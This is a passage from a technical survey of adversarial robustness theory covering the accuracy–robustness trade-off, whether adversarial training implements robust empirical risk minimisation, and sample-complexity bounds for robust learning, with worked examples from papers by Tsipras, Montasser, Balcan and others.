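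The exact definition gives the stronger guarantee about correctness, because if h has no exact loss at x, it gives the right answer at every point the adversary can reach. That guarantee is harder to obtain. With random examples alone, a learner can obtain it for almost no class unless it can assume something about the distribution. Still, low risk under one definition does not imply low risk under the other, as the first two rows of the table show.

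### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for data generated as follows:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
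3. Each of n weak features is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Let n = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts y, but the average of all n has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ρ = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

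Tsipras and colleagues prove that high ordinary accuracy limits the robust accuracy of any classifier. If a classifier's ordinary error is a, its robust accuracy is at most a·p/(1 − p), which is 19a here. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong and weak features point to different classes. If the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1, the input could be a clean one from class −1 with a misleading strong feature, or an attacked one from class +1 with a correct strong feature. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The strong feature is misleading with probability 0.05 and correct with probability 0.95, so a classifier that avoids clean errors by following the weak features loses 19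 times as much accuracy under attack as it gains on clean inputs.

More data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image experiments. When training images were scarce, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

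### Changing the definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that such results come from an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation. They introduce a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and count a change from x to z as adversarial only if

- h agrees with g at x,
- g gives x and z the same label, and
- h gives z a different label.

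A change that turns a 3 into a 5 therefore doesn't count. This definition is more lenient than the exact one, which also requires h to label the new 5 correctly. In the threshold example, the rule that always outputs 1 has no adversarial loss at x = 0.1, because it errs only where the true label has changed.

If g is the Bayes classifier, the trade-off disappears. Choosing h = g gives the lowest possible ordinary risk and no adversarial risk, so it minimises any weighted sum of the two. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes classifier relies mainly on the weak features. The attack usually changes its prediction, but this change no longer counts as adversarial.

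Whether the attack counts depends on whether the Bayes classifier is the right choice for the reference g. If g is instead a person who notices only the strong feature, the attack should still count, because it changes nothing that this person can see. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off can return when g is not Bayes optimal. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a classifier should match human judgement or use every statistical pattern that predicts the label.

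Suggala and colleagues also show that the usual definition causes no trade-off if the classes are far enough apart. The condition is that, with probability 1, the Bayes classifier gives the same label to an input and every point within ρ of it. They tested this on two squares separated by a gap of 2, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Robust linear classifiers kept the best possible error of 30% for ρ up to 1, but their error could rise for larger ρ. For CIFAR-10, they cite a user study suggesting that the condition fails for ℓ∞ budgets above 0.1, about three times the standard 8/255. They consider it unclear whether the condition holds at commonly used budgets.

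Even without a trade-off, ordinary training may not find the robust classifier. Suggala and colleagues construct a case in which the data lie in only a few of many dimensions, and ordinary gradient descent finds a classifier with optimal accuracy but an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

Other definitions let the required region vary from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) notes that a fixed radius lowers accuracy when the regions around differently labelled points overlap, and looks for the most robust classifier that still has the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires h to be constant around x only as far as a chosen Bayes classifier is constant. This loss depends on the Bayes classifier, so the learner cannot compute it from h, x and y alone.

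Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply a similar idea to classifiers that output probabilities. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x, f(x) the classifier's output, and D a measure of the distance between them. The usual robust error R and their alternative S, which they call SCORE, are

R = E[ max_{z ∈ U(x)} D(p(x), f(z)) ] and S = E[ max_{z ∈ U(x)} D(p(z), f(z)) ].

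The true probabilities, f = p, always make S zero, but they generally do not minimise R if p varies within U(x). As with c(z), the difficulty is that nobody knows p(z). Pang and colleagues get around this by proving that, if D satisfies the triangle inequality,

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in p within U(x). Lowering R therefore lowers an upper limit on S. But once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible value of S, because f has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional experiment with C ≈ 0.12, S began to rise when R reached about that value.

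For real images, Pang and colleagues train with a standard robust loss but replace its measure of distance with squared error. They report better results than existing methods under AutoAttack. This result supports the new loss but is only indirect evidence for the definition, since nobody can compute S on real images.

### Recent work on whether the trade-off is intrinsic

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) keep the constant-in-the-ball definition but allow the learner to use any classifier. For two classes with sufficiently regular densities, they prove that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier is close to the Bayes classifier's. The distance is at most proportional to ρ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ρ if it has corners. They attribute earlier trade-offs, including the one found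 by Tsipras and colleagues, to restricting the learner to simple classifiers such as linear ones.

This explanation does not fit the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because a small shift of the boundary can still change many labels. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a shift of ρ can affect most inputs because nearly all of them lie within ρ of the Bayes boundary. The example also violates the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, since its strong feature takes only two values and so has no density.

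Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but the number of samples needed grows roughly as ρ^(−Cn), where n is the input dimension and C is between 3/2 and 3. For n = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this is between 10^15 and 10^30 samples, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is therefore of little use for images with hundreds of pixels.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformer networks that learn a new classification task from examples supplied with the input. It finds that even with unlimited tasks and examples, adversarial training leaves these networks with a constant amount of extra clean error, except in one special case. This does not contradict the result for unrestricted classifiers, because these networks are linear.

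In practice, robust networks still lose clean accuracy. Bunzel compared models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Among models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only one of these 81 models was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. The comparison measures the loss under current methods and does not show how much of it better training or more data could remove.

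## Is adversarial training a form of robust empirical risk minimisation?

Many theorems on the sample complexity of robust learning concern an idealised method, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Given a class H and a training sample (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), RERM outputs a hypothesis

ĥ ∈ argmin_{h ∈ H} (1/m) Σᵢ max_{z ∈ U(xᵢ)} 1[h(z) ≠ yᵢ].

The inner maximum is the constant-in-the-ball loss, so ĥ is a hypothesis in H that an adversary can fool on the fewest training examples. The definition doesn't involve gradients or attacks, and it doesn't specify how to find ĥ.

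Recent theory closely links adversarial training, a practical procedure, to robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Montasser describes the practical methods as "heuristics implementing RERM". Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, call RERM "the formalization of adversarial training". Both papers build learning algorithms that use RERM as a ready-made subroutine, so their guarantees apply in practice only if some real procedure computes an RERM.

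### The argument for the identification

The simple loop adds counterexamples to the training set and refits. If it stops only when no training example has a counterexample left, the final classifier has a robust loss of 0 on every training example. No hypothesis can do better, so the classifier is an RERM.

For example, let H be the thresholds on a line, with ρ = 0.3 and two training points, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. The first fit might put the cut-off at 0.1. The attack then finds the counterexample 0.3, which lies in U(0) but gets the label 1. After adding 0.3 with the label 0, the learner might move the cut-off to 0.5. Since U(0) ends at 0.3 and U(1) starts at 0.7, no counterexample remains and the loop stops. (How many rounds such a loop can take is a separate matter, which depends on the class and on how the learner refits.)

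This argument works only in the realizable setting. If every member of H can be fooled on at least 7% of the training examples, the loop never meets its stopping condition and does not show when the current classifier has reached 7%.

For neural networks, the identification also needs four premises:

- The attack finds a counterexample whenever one exists.
- Minimising a smooth loss also minimises the number of training examples on which an adversary can succeed.
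- Alternating between attacking and training converges to a minimiser.
- The label copied from x to a perturbed point z is correct.

### Whether the attack finds every counterexample

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the training error under PGD is only a lower bound on the empirical robust risk. AutoAttack, for example, found further errors in networks already tested with PGD.

No efficient attack can be exact for all networks unless P = NP, even if the networks have only one hidden layer. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes every clause of a formula true, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". An efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

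To turn the formula into an attack problem, let each input coordinate zᵢ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ = ½ around x = (½, …, ½). If the formula has C clauses, with no variable repeated within a clause, let the network compute

g(z) = Σⱼ min(1, sⱼ(z)) − C · Σᵢ min(zᵢ, 1 − zᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the sum of the terms of clause j, such as z₁ + (1 − z₂) + z₃ for the clause above. ReLU units, which output max(0, t), can compute both kinds of minimum, since min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s) and min(z, 1 − z) = z − max(0, 2z − 1).

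When every coordinate is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero and g(z) is the number of true clauses. Rounding a fractional coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes each clause's term by at most the distance moved, while the penalty falls by C times that distance, so rounding never lowers g. The maximum of g over U(x) is therefore the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. The classifier outputs 1 if g(z) > C − ½ and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 at x, and U(x) contains a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

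This difficulty is a worst case, and networks trained on images may be easier to attack. For linear classifiers, a simple formula gives the exact attack. Other theoretical work avoids the difficulty by assuming that the learner has a perfect attack oracle, which Montasser notes is a way to implement robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM).

A result for PGD itself comes from Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023). They study two-class networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. Let q(z) = 1/(1 + e^M), where M is the margin at z, so that q(z) is above ½ exactly when the network gets z wrong. Suppose U(x) contains a point z* that the network gets wrong by a large enough margin. After T steps of size η, their version of PGD returns a point z with

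q(z*) ≤ 2q(z) + 4ρ²/(ηT).

The factor of 2 weakens this answer to the premise. Since q(z*) may be barely above ½, the bound guarantees only that q(z) is about ¼ or more after many steps. The margin at z could then be as high as ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so PGD might return a point that the network classifies correctly. The bound is still useful for training, because if training brings the average of q at the returned points close to 0, few examples will have a z* with q(z*) above ½.

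Certified training does without the search and minimises a proven upper bound on the robust loss. Bertolace and colleagues use a bound of this sort for a classifier whose score h changes by at most B times the distance between two inputs. No attack can then lower the margin by more than Bρ. Their loss,

φ(x, y) = max(0, 2 − y·h(x)/(Bρ)),

is at least 1 whenever the margin at x is Bρ or less, which includes every case in which an attack can succeed. An average φ of 0.05 on the training set therefore proves that at most 5% of the training examples have counterexamples.

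In the earlier linear example with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the margin was 1.5 and B = ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. For ρ = 0.3, φ = 2 − 1.5/1.05 ≈ 0.57, although the robust loss is 0. Because φ reaches 0 only at twice the margin that robustness requires, its minimiser need not be an RERM. The bound can also be very loose for deep networks if the available value of B is much larger than their sensitivity near the data.

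### Whether a smooth loss can replace the error count

Let p be the probability that a network gives to the correct class, so the cross-entropy is −ln p. With k classes, a cross-entropy below ln 2 means that p is above ½ and the network's answer is right. A cross-entropy above ln k means that p is below 1/k, so some other class has a higher probability and the answer is wrong. Between these values, which are 0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes, the answer may be right or wrong.

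An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose the wrong point. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct such a case. With ten classes, it could look like this:

| Point in U(x) | Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
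| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

Even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would choose A over B and miss the counterexample. This can't happen with two classes, because the point with the highest loss gives the correct class its lowest probability, so it is misclassified if any point is.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness. This is too strong if the attack finds the exact maximum. Every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the share of training examples with a counterexample is at most the average maximal cross-entropy divided by ln 2. If that average is 0.05, the share is at most 7.2%. In the table, point A's high loss at least keeps the example from being mistaken for a safe one.

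Robey and colleagues give the attacker and the learner different objectives. The attacker maximises the largest gap f(z)ⱼ − f(z)_y between the score of a wrong class j and that of the correct class y. This gap is positive exactly when the network errs, so maximising it exactly would find an adversarial example if one exists. The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the point the attacker finds. The attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result. Each search uses a gradient method, so it can still miss the maximum. They report about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, without the late rise in robust test error known as robust overfitting.

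Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's loss, replacing cross-entropy with a lower bound on the error count. In their experiments, this did not significantly change the trained networks' test performance, which suggests that the mismatch often does little harm.

The surrogate can also mislead the learner when no classifier reaches zero robust loss. Suppose every input is the point 0, half the examples have the label +1 and half −1, and the adversary can move the input anywhere between −ρ and ρ. The classifier answers with the sign of a score f. If f is positive everywhere in this interval, the robust risk is 50%, which is the best possible. If f takes both signs, the adversary can fool the classifier on every example. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, can rank the two cases in the wrong order:

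| Score in the interval | Average worst-case logistic loss | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| f(z) = 1 | 0.813 | 50% |
| f(z) = 0.01·z/ρ | 0.698 | 100% |

Flattening the second score further brings its loss arbitrarily close to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the lowest possible value, but its robust risk stays at 100%.

The same happens with every convex, decreasing loss φ of the margin. If a and b are the lowest and highest scores in the interval, the average worst-case loss is ½φ(a) + ½φ(−b). Since a ≤ b, this is at least ½φ(b) + ½φ(−b), which by convexity is at least φ(0). A nearly flat score that changes sign approaches this minimum. A surrogate is consistent if driving its risk to the minimum also drives the error to the minimum, so the example shows that no convex surrogate is consistent for the robust risk. The example doesn't show inconsistency without an adversary, because every prediction is then right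 half the time.

A loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1, and is flat elsewhere, handles this example correctly. It assigns a loss of ½ to the constant score 1 and a loss of 1 to any score that changes sign. But it is harder to minimise, because it is not convex and its gradient is zero on the flat parts.

These difficulties disappear if some network in the class has a positive margin throughout every training perturbation set. Scaling up its scores then drives the worst-case cross-entropy toward 0. Any network whose worst-case loss is below ln 2 on every training example is an RERM.

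### Whether alternating between attack and training converges

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) finds that alternating between attacking and refitting a classifier can fail even for linear classifiers with an exact attack. In the paper's model, the attacker perturbs every example in the worst way for the current classifier, and the learner then fits a new classifier to only the perturbed examples.

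Suppose one feature has mean 0.01y, where y is the label, and the attacker can shift it by at most ρ = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01y. The feature now indicates the wrong class, so the learner gives it a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift the original mean the other way, to 0.03y, so the learner makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

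They compared this alternating procedure with minimising the worst-case loss directly, using the formula for the best linear attack, which is RERM with a surrogate loss. The data had 2,000 dimensions, with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and many weak ones like the feature above. The alternating procedure had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation had 70% on both, because it relied mainly on the strong feature.

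The game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice, and the classifier at that equilibrium gives the weak features no weight. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker moves the mean of each weak feature exactly to 0, rather than past it, so the learner gains nothing by using the feature.

In practice, adversarial training usually takes only one gradient step before attacking again. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) that Balcan and colleagues used, the gradient on an attacked example with positive loss is

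−y·x + ρ·sign(w).

This is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, 1 − y(w·x) + ρ‖w‖₁, so the step is correct for RERM with that surrogate. A second step against the same attack may not be correct, because the worst attack may have changed after the first. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one step per attack. One extra step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 points, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20.

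The loop that keeps old counterexamples also avoids this cycle in the realizable setting. Each new classifier must classify all the stored points correctly, so the learner cannot return to an earlier classifier that misclassified one of them.

For networks, the usual justification for the single step is the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this corollary is false, because a step based on an exact worst-case point can still raise the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives the rate of change of the worst-case loss in a direction v as the largest value of v·∇_θ L(θ, z) over all maximisers z. If there are several maximisers, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at another.

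A small example shows how. Let

L(θ, z) = 2θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂,

with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is 2|θ₁| + |θ₂|, which equals 1 at θ = (0, 1). There z₂ must be 1, but every z₁ is equally bad for the learner. If the attack returns z = (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 leads to θ = (−0.2, 0.9). The worst-case loss has risen to 1.3. A smaller step would also raise it, whereas lowering θ₂ alone would reduce it.

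Real networks may often have several near-maximisers. In the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports the same spread of end points with similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found. Latorre and colleagues propose a descent direction based on the correct reading of the theorem. It made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network). They say that current theory cannot explain this.

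If the loss is convex in θ, training can still converge after a temporary rise in the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that the gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, meaning the slope of a linear function that touches the worst-case loss at θ and never exceeds it. In the example, the first step raised the loss but moved θ closer to the minimiser (0, 0), from a distance of 1 to 0.92. At the new θ the worst attack is z = (−1, 1), and another step of 0.1 gives θ = (0, 0.8), where the loss is 0.8. Subgradient methods converge on convex problems if the steps shrink suitably, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters.

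These results also assume that the attack finds an exact maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong solution to the inner maximisation can give a zero direction and stall training. This would happen in the example if the search returned z = (0, 0). Hanneke and Shaeiri note that smooth activation functions can outperform ReLU in adversarial training. These functions remove the kinks in the network but don't guarantee an exact or unique maximiser.

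Mianjy and Arora describe two earlier proofs that adversarial training converges for very wide networks, by Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020). The first needs a width exponential in the input dimension, while the second needs only polynomial width and covers ReLU networks. Both guarantee a small robust training error against the attack used in training, but neither proves that this attack finds the worst perturbations.

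Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack and the training together, for any width. They assume that inputs have length at most R and that a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin γ greater than ρ. Every step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps is also the number of samples. When the network is linear, an expected robust risk of at most ε requires at most

512(R + ρ)²/((γ − ρ)²ε²)

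examples. For R = 1, γ = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 6.2 million. Raising ρ to 0.15 increases it to about 27 million, because the budget is closer to the margin. For nonlinear networks, the guarantee covers only attacks that make the network err by more than a certain margin. The proof bounds the risk on new data directly, without showing that the network is an RERM.

### Whether the copied labels are correct

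This premise can fail only under the exact-in-the-ball definition, and only when the true label changes within U(x). Gourdeau considers such changes generally unlikely for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are far apart, but not for MNIST.

Wrong labels can also keep the loop from stopping. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and ρ = 0.3, with training points −0.1 (label 0) and 0.1 (label 1). The point 0 lies in both perturbation sets, so no classifier has zero constant-in-the-ball loss on both examples. The loop may add 0 with each label in turn, and then no classifier fits the training set, even though the true labelling makes no mistakes.

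Under the exact definition, the best solution is to ask for the true labels. Gourdeau builds robust ERM algorithms this way, using a local equivalence query that checks whether the hypothesis matches the true labelling throughout U(x) and returns a counterexample if it does not. The query also performs the exact search that PGD does not, but it requires far more information than a labelled training set contains.

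### What the identification licenses

If an exact search or a certificate proves that no training example has a counterexample, the classifier is an RERM under the constant-in-the-ball definition, however it was trained. Under the exact definition, the label copied from each training example must also be correct throughout that example's perturbation set. Any theorem that holds for every RERM then applies to the classifier, but this does not show that RERM does well on new data.

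If a PGD search fails on every training example, the network resists PGD, but the theorems require it to classify every point in U(x) correctly, so the same conclusion does not follow. When the training loss stays well above zero, the case for treating adversarial training as robust empirical risk minimisation is weaker still, because even with an exact attack, training may not have found the member of H with the lowest robust loss.

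Treating adversarial training as robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) also does not settle how much computation robust learning takes. Montasser's algorithm is efficient in the realizable setting if RERM is efficient for the given class and perturbation set, but adversarial training does not establish that RERM is efficient for neural networks. A proof that some badly chosen robust empirical risk minimiser fails does not show that adversarial training fails, since gradient descent may find a better one, although a proof that every member of H fails would apply to adversarial training within H.

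## How many samples a single robust ERM needs, and when no number is enough

A robust ERM has the lowest average robust loss on the training sample of any hypothesis in H. The usual way to show that it also does well on new data is to prove uniform convergence, which means that a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of the robust risk of all hypotheses in H at once. All robust losses below are constant-in-the-ball.

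Let R(h) be the robust risk of h, R̂(h) its average robust loss on the sample, ĥ the RERM and h* the best hypothesis in H. If R and R̂ differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H, then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ minimises R̂. The argument covers every RERM, however it chooses between hypotheses that fit the sample equally well.

### The VC dimension of the robust losses

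The sample size needed for uniform convergence depends on the robust loss class, which contains the robust loss of each h in H as a function of the example (x, y). Researchers often call its VC dimension, d_U, the adversarial VC dimension. The classical bounds apply with d_U in place of d, so up to a constant factor, an RERM needs at most (d_U·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

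Without an adversary, d_U equals d, because knowing y and whether h(x) = y is the same as knowing h(x). An adversary makes the loss depend on the labels h gives throughout U(x), so two hypotheses that agree on every training input can have different robust losses, and d_U can exceed d.

d_U can also be smaller than d. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, consider an infinite input space, the class of all possible classifiers, and an adversary who can turn any input into any other. The VC dimension d is infinite. But against such an adversary only the two constant classifiers can avoid robust loss, so d_U = 1, and in the realizable setting one example is enough.

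For thresholds on a line, d_U = d = 1 because the robust loss is the ordinary loss at a shifted point. If x has label 1, a threshold has zero robust loss exactly when it labels x − ρ correctly, since every other point of U(x) lies further to the right. If x has label 0, it only needs to label x + ρ correctly.

If H is finite, the counting argument for ordinary learning still works with robust risk in place of error. Robust ERM over the 2^100 spam rules considered earlier therefore still needs only about 1,480 messages for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whatever the perturbation sets, provided that some rule has zero robust risk.

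### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b has a worst-case margin of y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ρ. Its robust loss is 1 when this margin is zero or negative. The margin is linear in the n coordinates of y·x and in y, with −ρ‖w‖₁ as a constant. The robust losses therefore behave like linear classifiers in n + 1 dimensions, which gives d_U ≤ n + 2. Other norms change only the constant term.

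Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that the adversarial VC dimension of linear classifiers in n dimensions is exactly n + 1, the same as without an adversary. The standard sample bound for a linear classifier on 784 pixels is therefore the same at every perturbation budget. A larger budget can still raise the robust risk of the best linear classifier, and more data cannot lower that risk.

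### A limited number of perturbations

For an arbitrary class, a bound is still possible if each U(x) contains at most k points. Suppose the robust losses shatter N examples. Together their perturbation sets contain at most kN points, and the labels that h gives those points determine its robust loss on all N examples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label kN points in at most (ekN/d)^d ways. Shattering requires 2^N patterns of losses, so

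2^N ≤ (ekN/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster than the right, so N is at most of order d·log k. Attias (2024) states this bound on d_U in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, along with the resulting sample sizes for RERM. These are of order d·log k/ε in the realizable setting, up to a factor of log(1/ε), and d·log k/ε² in the agnostic setting, plus the usual terms in δ. A slightly cruder count in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives d·log(dk).

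For example, suppose the adversary can flip up to 2 of 100 bits, so that k = 5,051, and H is any class with d = 100. The inequality gives N ≤ 1,790, so d_U is at most about 18 times d. The sample size bound grows by a smaller factor. A classical argument shows that the probability that some hypothesis has robust risk above ε but no robust loss on the sample is at most 2·G·2^(−εm/2), where G is the largest possible number of loss patterns on 2m examples. Here G ≤ (2ekm/d)^d. Setting the probability bound to 1% and ε to 0.05 gives about 99,000 examples, slightly more than double the roughly 45,000 for k = 1.

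The same calculation gives a much larger sample size for images. With 784 pixels and 17 allowed values per pixel, there are k = 17^784 possible perturbations, and the result for linear classifiers is about 100 million examples. Using d_U ≤ 786 instead reduces this to about 354,000, so the number of perturbations is a poor measure of difficulty when the hypotheses have a simple geometric structure.

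*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gave a bound of order d·k·log k/ε². Montasser and his co-authors reduced the dependence on k to roughly log k, but only for an improper learner, and did not know whether RERM could match it. The later counting argument shows that RERM can also achieve this logarithmic dependence.

The larger factor, k, still appears in a bound for a related problem. In the 2018 model, the learner outputs a mixture of hypotheses and draws one at random for each prediction. The loss is the fraction of the mixture that is wrong at the worst point of U(x). For this loss, Attias lists sample bounds of order kd/ε² and d·log k/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and leaves open whether d·log k/ε² is enough.

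### Bounds that depend on norms

If U(x) is a full ball, k is infinite. For classifiers that output a score, a different measure, Rademacher complexity, can take the size of the weights into account. It measures how well the scores of a class can match random signs on m inputs. It is defined as the maximum of (1/m)·Σσᵢh(xᵢ) over all h in the class, averaged over all choices of the signs σᵢ = ±1. A class with low complexity cannot fit noise, so a good fit to real data is more informative.

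The adversarial version replaces the scores with worst-case margins. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, this subtracts ρ‖w‖₁ from each margin. The mean of m random signs is typically about 1/√m in size, and the learner gains from the extra term only when the mean is negative. The term therefore adds at most

ρ · max‖w‖₁ / (2√m)

to the complexity. If the class limits the Euclidean length of w to W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√n. For n = 784 and ρ = 0.3, the addition is then at most 4.2·W/√m. If the class instead limits ‖w‖₁ to W, the addition is at most 0.15·W/√m, whatever the number of pixels.

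Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett proved tight bounds of this kind in 2019. They found that an adversary never lowers the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, and that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless the class limits ‖w‖₁. They also found a dependence on dimension for neural networks. Khim and Loh instead replaced each classifier with a transformed function whose ordinary risk is an upper bound on the robust risk. In 2020 Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extended the linear analysis to attacks measured in any ℓ_r norm, and bounded the adversarial complexity of networks with one hidden layer without using a surrogate.

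Bertolace and colleagues give a bound based on their loss φ(x, y) = max(0, 2 − y·h(x)/(Bρ)), where B again limits how fast the score h can change. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ (1/m)·Σφ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + 2·Rad/(Bρ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where Rad is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. For linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ B and inputs of Euclidean length at most u, Rad is at most uB/√m, so the middle term is at most 2u/(ρ√m). With u = 1 and a Euclidean budget of ρ = 0.1, bringing this term down to 0.05 takes 160,000 examples.

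Doubling the budget to 0.2 reduces the number to 40,000 but raises the first term, the average of φ on the training set. The loss φ reaches zero only at a margin of 2Bρ, so a larger budget makes it harder to keep small. The smaller number therefore doesn't mean that a stronger adversary makes learning easier. Bertolace and colleagues conclude that robustness changes the sample complexity only by constants, but they use the same φ for the comparison without an adversary. Ordinary learning could use a loss that requires a smaller margin.

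### A class that no proper learner can learn

All of these results rely on uniform convergence, which Montasser et al. showed can fail completely. They constructed a class with d = 1 for which d_U is arbitrarily large. A version with four inputs shows how this works.

Four inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, all labeled 1, are far enough apart that their perturbation sets U(xᵢ) do not overlap. The class contains one hypothesis h_T for each of the 16 subsets T of {1, 2, 3, 4}. For each i in T, h_T labels one "private" point in U(xᵢ) as 0, and it labels every other point 1. No two hypotheses share a private point, and none of the private points is an input xᵢ. Each index i belongs to 8 of the 16 subsets, so each U(xᵢ) contains 8 private points.

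The hypothesis h_T has a robust loss of 1 on xᵢ exactly when i is in T. All 16 patterns of loss therefore occur, so the robust losses shatter the four examples.

The ordinary VC dimension is still 1. To shatter two points, the class would have to give them all four pairs of labels. If both are private points of the same h_T, then h_T labels both 0 and every other hypothesis labels both 1, so their labels never differ. If they are private points of different hypotheses, no hypothesis labels both 0. A point that is not private always gets the label 1. The argument holds for any number of inputs, so with N inputs d remains 1 while d_U is N.

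For such a class, an RERM can fit the sample and still have high robust risk. Suppose the distribution is uniform over N inputs and the sample contains at most half of them. Let T be the set of inputs missing from the sample. The hypothesis h_T has no robust loss on the sample, so an RERM can return it. But an adversary can fool h_T on every input in T, so its robust risk is at least 50%.

This class still has an easy solution, since the hypothesis for the empty set labels every point 1 and is robust everywhere. A proper learner that always chose it would succeed. To defeat every proper learner, Montasser and his co-authors keep only hypotheses that fail on a fixed number of inputs. In the small version, keep the six that fail on exactly two, and write h₁₂ for the one that fails on x₁ and x₂. Suppose the distribution is uniform over x₁ and x₂, and the learner has seen only x₁:

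| Hypothesis | Robust loss on the sample | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| h₁₂ | 1 | 100% |
| h₁₃ | 1 | 50% |
| h₁₄ | 1 | 50% |
| h₂₃ | 0 | 50% |
| h₂₄ | 0 | 50% |
| h₃₄ | 0 | 0% |

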